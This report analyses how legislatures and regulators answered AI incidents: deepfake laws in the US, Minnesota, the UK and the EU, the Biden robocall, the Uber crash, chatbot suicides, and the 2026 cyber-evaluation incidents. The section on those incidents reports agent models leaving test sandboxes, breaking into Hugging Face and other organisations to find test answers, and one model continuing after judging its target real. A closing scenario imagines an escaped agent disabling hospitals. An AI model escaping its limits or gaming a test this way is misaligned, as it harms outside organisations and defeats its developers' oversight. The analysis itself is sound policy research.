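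On 17 November, ten months after her first appearance at the Capitol, Paris Hilton returned to ask the House to vote on the bill. She said more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. The campaign now had a famous victim willing to lobby in person, which it never had with Swift. The House had still not voted by 2 December. If it does not vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse for a second time.

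### Minnesota's ban on nudification technology

Minnesota passed a law that targets toolmakers. It forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate body parts when the original photograph does not. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. The state senate passed the bill unanimously and only one member of the state house withheld support, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The governor signed it in May, and it took effect on 1 August.

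The push for this bill began before the Grok scandal. Minnesota legislators were considering a ban in early 2025, after a group of women discovered that a man they knew had used a nudification site to make fake nudes of them and dozens of others. As in Elliston Berry's case in Texas, ordinary victims had found a legislator willing to help. The scandal may be why the bill passed in 2026 and not in the previous session. The state told the appeals court that it had acted against a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products like Grok Imagine.

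xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. It was then also facing a class action over Grok and child abuse images, as Stan (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*, noted. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the sequence. Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction too, mainly for the same reason and because xAI had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win on free speech. On 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold during the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons.

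The argument that the ban is too broad does not come only from xAI. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for Grok but considers the law "pretty clearly unconstitutional". Masnick compares it with Minnesota's older law on sharing private sexual images. The state's supreme court upheld that law in 2020, after applying strict scrutiny, a test that requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. The older law survived for five reasons:

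- It defined the forbidden images precisely and required that the person depicted could reasonably expect privacy.
- It applied only to people who shared an image intentionally.
- It had seven exemptions, including medical treatment, science, education and matters of public interest.
- It applied only when the person had not consented.
- It covered only private speech.

Masnick gives the most weight to limits based on consent and intent. A ban that depends on what a picture shows, whether or not the subject agreed, could apply to an adult performer altering her own photographs or a surgeon showing a patient the likely result of an operation. xAI also says the fines could apply to images that are not sexual or even suggestive (Coleman, 2026, *Musk's X.AI Sues to Stop Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Ban*). In response to the state's point about children, Masnick says that images of child sexual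 abuse were already illegal and that a law confined to AI versions of them might have survived, but Minnesota did not limit its ban to minors.

Minnesota replies that the law is narrowly tailored, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The state could fairly add that a toolmaker seldom knows whether the woman in an uploaded photograph has consented, so a consent rule is harder to apply to a company than to an individual who knows her. But a legislature could require companies to check. The missing limits therefore look more like a drafting fault than an unavoidable result of regulating tools.

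Minnesota's law had some effect before the courts finished reviewing it. xAI said it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act gave the company no comparable reason to withdraw a feature.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government could act quickly because Parliament had already passed most of what it needed. In February 2026, within weeks of the scandal, ministers brought into force the offence of creating a sexual deepfake, which Parliament had passed in 2025. The scandal cannot have prompted their plan to ban the supply of nudification tools, because they announced it in December 2025, shortly before the Grok images became news.

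Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. That maximum is far larger than any single penalty under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the process is slow. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the case in mid-October, nine months after opening it. Separately, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in September that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

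The EU made the largest change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The proposal did not ban nudification tools, but legislators added a ban after the Grok scandal. The European Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December.

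The AI Act now bans selling, deploying or using an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company can still offer a general image generator if it builds in adequate safeguards, such as detection of abusive requests (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

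The EU's ban is better drafted than Minnesota's law, because it depends on consent and sets out how companies can comply. It also covers fakes that show only nudity, which the EU's 2024 directive does not. But a picture of a woman in a bikini does not obviously show "intimate parts", so the ban may miss one of the most common kinds of image Grok made. The Commission could clarify this in its guidelines, which were still a draft when the ban took effect. They are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

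The ban came in a package that also postponed other duties under the AI Act to make compliance easier for companies. The scandal produced a strict rule against the harm it had publicized, but legislators still delayed rules against harms that fewer people had noticed. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that one frightening incident will lead to broad regulation of AI.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement. The Commission had also started with companies it can reach. It had demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

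### Compared with January 2024

The table counts months from 24 January 2024, when the Swift images reached X, and from 29 December 2025, the first day covered by the Center's estimate.

| Incident | Response | Months | Main target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift | Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act | 6 | Users | Lapsed in the House |
| Swift | President signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act | 16 | Users and platforms | In force |
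| Grok | Senate passes the DEFIANCE Act again | Under 1 | Users | No House vote |
| Grok | Ofcom opens its investigation | Under 1 | Platform | Update published in October |
| Grok | UK creation offence takes effect | Under 2 | Users | In force |
| Grok | Minnesota's governor signs the ban | About 4 | Toolmakers | On hold during the appeal |
| Grok | European Parliament approves the ban | Under 6 | Toolmakers | In force since 2 December |

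Governments acted sooner after Grok, and for the first time some of them targeted the companies that supply the tools. But the table lists measures that came after the scandal, whether or not the scandal caused them. The British offence and the Minnesota bill were already under way. The clearest case of a new rule that Grok caused is the European ban, which was not in the proposal published a month before the scandal but was in the law that followed it.

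Congress's response had little to do with the scale of the harm. A federal law followed within sixteen months of the Swift images, which depicted one woman, although a Texas schoolgirl's case explains that law better. In the eleven months after the Grok images, which depicted a great many people, Congress passed no law in response. The comparison won't be exact for another five months, but the bill that would have to pass looked no closer to a House vote in November than in January.

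### Do repeated incidents add up?

Deepfake scandals add up when earlier ones have left legislation to build on. When the Grok scandal broke, the Senate had a bill it had already passed, British ministers had an offence waiting to take effect, and the EU was already amending its AI law. This fits the disaster research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, in which opportunities for change come more from accumulated experience than from single events. It fits less well with Gwern's fear that people become used to repeated failures, because after eight years of deepfake scandals, the reaction to Grok was faster than to any earlier one.

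Between 2018 and 2026 legislators learned to write better definitions, and their attention moved from election fakes to sexual ones and from users to toolmakers. More incidents will probably continue these trends, but they are less likely to help laws survive First Amendment challenges, because strict scrutiny requires narrow drafting and public anger tends to produce broad drafting. They also won't help much when House leaders can decline to schedule a vote. The DEFIANCE Act already had the support of the whole Senate, dozens of House co-sponsors from both parties and no declared opponents, so another scandal would probably add little.

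An earlier law may even make a later one less likely. By January 2026, members of Congress could tell constituents that the TAKE IT DOWN Act had dealt with deepfakes, despite its gaps. Nobody has shown that this weakened support for the DEFIANCE Act, and the Senate's vote suggests that it did not in that chamber. But such an effect in the House would help explain why its leaders could take no action on the bill for most of a year with so few apparent political consequences.

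## Do other AI incidents show the same pattern?

Other AI incidents show the same pattern in one respect. Governments have responded quickly when an agency already had the power to act, and much more slowly when the response needed a new federal statute. The amount of harm poorly predicts how fast they respond. A fake phone call that injured nobody led to a federal ruling in 18 days, while Congress had passed no law on self-driving cars almost eight years after one killed a pedestrian.

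### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, announced that the federal law on robocalls applies to AI-generated voices.

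The FCC could move this fast because it did not need a new law from Congress. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already prohibited most calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, so the agency only had to decide that a cloned voice counts as "artificial". It had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, and 26 state attorneys general supported this reading of the law. The incident therefore probably affected the date of the ruling more than its content.

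The ruling was also narrow. It does not apply to a fake video of a candidate on social media, and a caller may still use a cloned voice if the recipient has agreed to such calls. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under an older law against disguising a caller's number, so it did not need the ruling to fine him. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. That same month, the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing lawsuits under the 1991 act do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of it. An agency can issue a ruling much faster than Congress can pass a statute, but the ruling is less secure.

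### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the collision, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking away from the road. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state within about a week, and the company resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh nine months later.

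Congress was already considering legislation on automated vehicles when the crash happened. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, a month later. Both would have let manufacturers sell many more vehicles that did not meet existing safety standards, and would have stopped states from setting their own performance rules for automated vehicles. Several Democratic senators had already objected that the Senate bill did too little for safety. The crash made their case easier to argue, and the Senate bill lapsed at the end of 2018.

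The lack of a federal statute after a visible death is therefore ambiguous evidence against the warning-shot theory. The law that Congress was about to pass would have loosened the rules, and the crash may have helped to stop it, a possible response that a count of new statutes would miss.

Federal regulators eventually acted. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defective vehicles and order recalls, but it does not approve new cars before they go on the road. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Tempe crash but cannot make rules, recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments. NHTSA instead ordered companies in June 2021 to report crashes involving automated driving. Crashes of Teslas on Autopilot had drawn attention in the meantime, so the Tempe crash was at most one cause of that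 order. In early 2026 a House subcommittee was considering another SELF DRIVE Act.

### Teenage suicides and chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Causation is harder to establish in these cases than with a deepfake, because a suicide usually has several causes.

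California passed a law anyway. State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit became news, and Garcia campaigned for it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

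The history resembles that of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in which a mother's persistence mattered more than a sudden national shock. Padilla wrote SB 243 before Raine died, so the death cannot explain why he wrote it, but Raine's parents sued seven weeks before Newsom signed the bill, and their suit may have made a veto harder. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots met demanding safety conditions. He thought AB 1064 was so broad that it could amount to a ban for minors. By then, some child-safety groups had withdrawn their support from SB 243 because late amendments had weakened it.

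On 11 September 2025, sixteen days after the Raines sued, the Federal Trade Commission used an existing power to order seven companies to explain how they protect children from harm by companion chatbots. On 28 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The next day, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that lawmakers advanced online child safety measures at the end of the year. Congress also enacted what the roundup calls "very limited guardrails" on AI in the annual defence act, but the roundup's examples concern how intelligence agencies test the AI they use.

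### AI agents that broke into other organisations

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, working as an agent, had left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks and had made them less likely to refuse such work. The models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intruder, and had made the break-in public the week before OpenAI's disclosure.

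The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. One model continued after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real, whereas the most recent model stopped when it reached that conclusion.

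These incidents meet most of Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. They were sudden and unusual, they showed that much greater harm was possible, and the public and Congress learned of them from the same announcements. AI's role was also not in doubt, because the developers named their own models.

People still disagreed about what the incidents meant. "Was this really running amok? No," the cybersecurity academic Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Woodward thought the agent had done what it was asked and cheated. Anthropic considered its own cases closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, the attempt to give models the aims their developers intend. Hugging Face and OpenAI both accepted that AI had carried out the attack, and both still wanted more use of AI in response. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive,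 argued that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. OpenAI said that models with advanced cyber abilities could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The companies reacted before any government did. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved and tightened its infrastructure, accepting that this would slow its research. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review. Both arranged outside assessments by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The companies acted quickly, as Uber had when it suspended road tests, but they did so voluntarily and could relax the controls later.

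### Which federal proposals did the incidents cause?

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI (the most capable models), none of which had become law. One was well under way before July, so not all three were responses to the agent incidents.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require large developers to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company might get around oversight. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up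 to $1 million a day. President Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models days before the draft's release.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the two representatives introduced the draft's frontier-model provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) traces the bill to the earlier draft, so the two-day gap makes the response look faster than it was. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the same week, counts seven weeks between the draft and the bill and calls that fast for Congress on any subject.

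The bill's definitions were probably not written in response to the Hugging Face break-in. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison with state laws, notes that the June draft did not require developers to report a model that deceived them to evade their controls. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the introduced bill by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists both such deception and loss of control as "critical safety incidents". The summary is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI made its disclosure, so the drafters had almost certainly settled the wording already. An analyst with only the introduced bill could miss this and credit the break-in with the change. The deception clause also excludes behaviour during a designed evaluation, which is when the break-ins took place. A bill written in response to them would probably have dealt with that case explicitly.

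Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran also introduced a bill on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The break-in may have influenced the date of the announcement, but two days is very little time to write a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party.

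The incidents more clearly caused what happened next. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of FRONTIER's original sponsors, sought to add language on containing AI systems because of the Hugging Face break-in. This is good evidence that the break-in had an effect, because the request was new, came from someone who had already approved the earlier text, and addressed the specific failure.

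By September, legislators were using the vocabulary of the warning-shot theory themselves. On the 16th, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders for urgent action, writing that Congress could still respond "to these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The same day, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of other organisations cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

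But these letters came eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The August recess explains part of the delay, though a new round of warnings from AI researchers and executives in September probably explains the timing better. Trahan's office mentioned both the cyberattacks and the warnings. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) begins with that week's warnings before turning to rogue agents. Democratic Senator Adam Schiff also said he had studied the subject for four years, so the incidents did not create his interest in it.

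Dozens of AI bills were before the two chambers of Congress, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none had reached the House floor. The main obstacles were political. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president who remained opposed to regulation.

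An open policy window can also help weaker proposals pass. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and worried that passing it would block stronger rules. A policy window helps those who have a proposal ready, and a company with policy staff in Washington is likely to have one.

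### The three bills in December

The two newer proposals came after the incidents. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service.

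Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the two with a revised version of FRONTIER. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would require beforehand:

- **FRONTIER** relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR** also uses independent evaluators, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
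- **SAFE AI** would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

SAFE AI fits the July incidents best. OpenAI's unreleased model was for internal research only, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Hugging Face would also have had a clearer claim against OpenAI under the bill's liability provision. But most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if the president had signed it in December, they would have begun in mid-2028, almost two years after the break-in.

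The proposals have become stronger since June. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, whereas none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. The incidents probably contributed to this change, but they were not the only pressure. Safety groups attacked the override as soon as the draft appeared, and ARI was running advertisements in Trahan's home state before the Hugging Face break-in became public. Democrats were also due to take control of Congress in January 2027. But Obernolte did not formally sponsor the stronger version of FRONTIER, and any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

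The executive branch went further than Congress without a new statute. In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The framework developed from a policy Trump set before the incidents, and the reason for the auditing deadline is less clear. Both arrangements depend on the president, who could end them faster than Congress could repeal a law.

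### The European Commission

The European Commission already had a law to apply, the AI Act, which lets it investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. Those enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, but legislators had set that date two years earlier. The incidents gave the Commission a reason to use the powers but played no part in creating them.

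In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, including whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

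The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and the models broke into other systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already disputing this point in October. People familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. A regulator that already has a power can therefore take a quick first step, but the power may not cover the incident. The FCC had an easier task, because a cloned voice is clearly artificial.

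### Dates, powers and delays

The table counts from the incident unless it states another starting point.

| Incident | Date | Harm | Responsible body | Existing legal power | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | 21 January 2024 | Thousands of deceptive calls | FCC | 1991 law on robocalls | Ruling on AI voices | 18 days |
| Uber crash | 18 March 2018 | One death | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Investigations and recalls | Crash-reporting order, June 2021 | 39 months |
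| Uber crash | 18 March 2018 | One death | Congress | Could pass a statute | None by early 2026 | Nearly 8 years without one |
| Chatbot suicides | February 2024 and April 2025 | Deaths of two teenagers in the best-known cases | California's legislature and governor | Could pass a statute | SB 243, October 2025 | 20 months from the first death, 12 from the first lawsuit |
| Chatbot suicides | February 2024 and April 2025 | Deaths of two teenagers in the best-known cases | Federal Trade Commission | Could demand information | Orders to seven companies, September 2025 | 16 days from the Raine lawsuit |
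| AI agents | Disclosed 21 and 30 July 2026 | Break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations | Congress | Could pass a statute | Three proposals, none law | Over 4 months without one |
| AI agents | Disclosed 21 and 30 July 2026 | Break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations | European Commission | AI Act, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | Requests for information, October | Under 3 months |

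The quickest entries are an interpretation of an old law and two sets of demands for information. These are much smaller steps than a new statute, so the differences in speed partly reflect what each body was trying to do. The car-safety agency also took more than three years despite having some power, which shows that an agency must be willing as well as able to act. Grok fits the same pattern, since the British regulator was able to open an investigation within weeks but was still working on it nine months later.

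### Why famous incidents give a misleading rate

These four incidents cannot show how often an AI incident leads to a law, because all of them received wide coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 AI incidents occur in a year, 20 become famous, and legislators respond to eight of the famous ones and two of the rest. The response rate would be 40% among the famous incidents but only 1% among all incidents.

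The problem is worse if laws make incidents famous. Elliston Berry's case is known across the United States largely because it led to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Girls in other towns suffered the same abuse, but most people have never heard of them. Anyone who looks for legislation only after well-known cases will miss these other cases.

Other incidents remain unknown for months or forever. Anthropic's incidents began in April 2026, but the company did not find them until July, and the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic might not have looked if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident. Whether anyone notices a failure inside an AI company depends heavily on whether the company investigates and publishes what it finds. State laws on frontier AI do not reliably solve this because, as FPF explains, their definitions of a reportable incident often require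 actual harm such as death, injury or property loss.

A better study would begin with an incident database, classify each incident by what observers knew on the day, and then search for legislation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used incident records in a related way but did not look at changes in the law. For deepfakes, Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo's collection of state bills could supply the legislative data. The researchers would need to know when work on each bill began, as well as when a member introduced it. Otherwise they would record FRONTIER as a response that took two days.

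### Do incidents change public opinion?

After the Uber crash, more American drivers said they were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash, according to American Automobile Association surveys of about 1,000 adults each. Chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point rise with samples of that size. The figure was still 71% a year later, a slower decline than Downs's account of public attention might suggest.

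A Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California five days after Herzberg, and that death could also have contributed to the rise in fear. The figure had already been 78% in early 2017, so the crash may have reversed most of a recent fall in fear rather than pushed it to a new high. The surveys asked about riding in a self-driving car, and someone can refuse to do that without wanting Congress to regulate the cars.

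Polls taken only after an incident are much less informative. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll published in December 2026 in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. That preference may reflect the agent incidents, the warnings from researchers, worries about jobs, or opinions people already held years ago.

A survey experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would show a random half of the participants a news report about an incident, show the other half an unrelated article, and ask everyone the same questions about regulation. They would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 55%. They should ask again some weeks later, because a rise that fades within a day would not help a bill that takes a year to pass.

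Even a large effect might matter little where most people already want a law. 84% of Americans favoured banning deepfake pornography, so another scandal could have raised support by at most 16 points. After Tempe, fear rose by ten points and stayed high, but Congress passed no law.

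## Does the deepfake record carry over to catastrophic AI risk?

The deepfake record carries over in part. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI kills a great many people or permanently escapes human control. The record is a fair guide to how slowly Congress writes a new statute, even when almost nobody opposes its aim. But sexual deepfakes did not make politicians fear for their own lives, so the record is a poor guide to what they would do if they had that fear. Some differences between the two problems suggest that the record is too discouraging, and others that it is too encouraging. The differences that make it too encouraging look more important, because they mostly affect whether a legislature adopts a law, the stage where the response to deepfakes stalled.

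### Scoring three cases

The conditions in the table below come from disaster research and AI safety writing on when shocks change policy. The last column uses an invented case in which an unreleased AI agent escapes from its developer, copies itself onto rented servers, and disables hospital networks in several countries while trying to obtain more computing power. Engineers take five days to stop it, and dozens of patients die. This would be a serious loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot promptly stop it. It would be far worse than the real break-ins of July 2026.

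| Condition | Deepfake abuse before 2024 | The Swift case | Invented loss-of-control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice quickly and feel the importance | Partly. Reporters covered the abuse from 2017, but most people saw only scattered stories. | Yes. The images drew tens of millions of views and a White House response within two days. | Yes. Hospitals in several countries would fail at once. |
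| They can trace it to a cause | Yes. A deepfake is by definition the work of AI. | Yes. Nobody disputed that AI had made the images. | Partly. The agent would leave records, but its developer would hold many of them and experts would argue over why it acted. |
| A workable remedy exists | Partly. Congress could have adapted state laws, but its first bills had serious faults. | Yes. Legislators could build on state laws and a federal right to sue. | Partly. Congress has bills on oversight, but nobody knows how to make a very capable agent reliably safe. |
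| Organised people push the remedy | Partly. Campaigners were active, but most victims were scattered or silent. | Yes. A victims' group helped write a bill that senators introduced within a week. | Yes. Safety groups and members of both parties already have proposals. |
| Opponents are weak, divided or willing to settle | Partly. Nobody defended the abuse, but studios and free-speech advocates objected to particular bills. | Yes. Large platforms endorsed the law that passed. | No. Strict limits would cost developers money, and governments would fear helping a rival. |
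| Action comes before attention fades | No. Six years of intermittent attention produced no federal ban. | Partly. The Senate passed a bill within six months, but the law took sixteen. | Unknown. Nobody can score this before the event. |
| The event is a surprise | Partly. DeepNude startled people in 2019, but the abuse then became familiar. | Partly. Fakes of Swift were old, but an audience of that size was new. | Partly. The deaths would be a shock, but films and the July break-ins have made rogue AI a familiar idea. |

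Adding up the entries would be a mistake, because one missing condition can be enough to stop a law. The Swift case scores best of the three, but the bill that most directly followed it died in the House. The invented incident scores well on attention and advocacy, which early deepfake abuse lacked, but worst on opposition.

That entry is also the least certain. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, report that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who lead three of the main AI companies, now back calls to slow AI down, perhaps for self-serving reasons. If they accepted binding limits after an incident, they might play the part DuPont played in the ozone treaty. The scores also depend on the details of the invented case. If the AI had helped someone make a virus, for example, investigators might never establish that it was involved.

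### Why the record may make the theory look too weak

Most of the known victims of deepfake abuse were women and girls, many of them lived outside the United States, and speaking publicly often brought them more abuse. Hospital patients, by contrast, come from every group that votes, and their relatives could campaign without facing that abuse. Congress may therefore have been slow to act on deepfakes more because of who the victims were than because of any general weakness in how governments respond to AI. Congress failed similarly over real intimate images, which involved no AI, and this supports the explanation.

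The harm from deepfakes also built up gradually, so for six years there was no single day when everyone learned of it. A loss-of-control incident could be much more sudden, but *If Anyone Builds It* argues that it might not be. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of mental work, would not destroy a tenth of the planet. Early escape attempts would be clumsy and happen in laboratories, and slightly better attempts later would no longer be news. If this is right, the approach to a catastrophe could look more like the early years of deepfakes than like the invented hospital case.

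Another difference is that hardly any officials felt personally threatened by sexual deepfakes. Lauren Book in Florida and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in Congress had both been targets, and both led bills, which suggests that legislators may be more likely to act when they are threatened themselves. But two politicians are a very small sample, and deepfakes of candidates are evidence against this idea. Those threatened legislators' own careers, and Congress had not banned them either by the end of 2023.

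### Krueger's argument from self-preservation

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who wants governments to stop the development of more advanced AI, based an argument on this difference in 2026. He thinks people who expect inaction are comparing AI with the wrong set of cases. With most past dangers, politicians could safely wait for a disaster before acting, because it would probably kill somebody else. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, including the politicians, without a smaller incident happening first. Krueger argues that if politicians understood this, they would have a selfish reason to act in advance and would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power.

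Krueger's main example is nuclear weapons. Governments recognised what these weapons could do before anyone detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union at least said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

Soares doubts that a warning shot would be enough. Krueger doubts that governments need one, and suggests that job losses or public statements by experts could also create the will to act. Krueger reports that concern about AI has grown for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026. Events in September 2026 partly support this view. Although no catastrophe had occurred, a warning from a former Anthropic employee set off a new debate about extinction while calls for oversight were growing, as Cheng (2026) describes in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*. But attention is only an early step, and Scribner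 (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, reported that the ways to prevent a catastrophe "face tremendous roadblocks".

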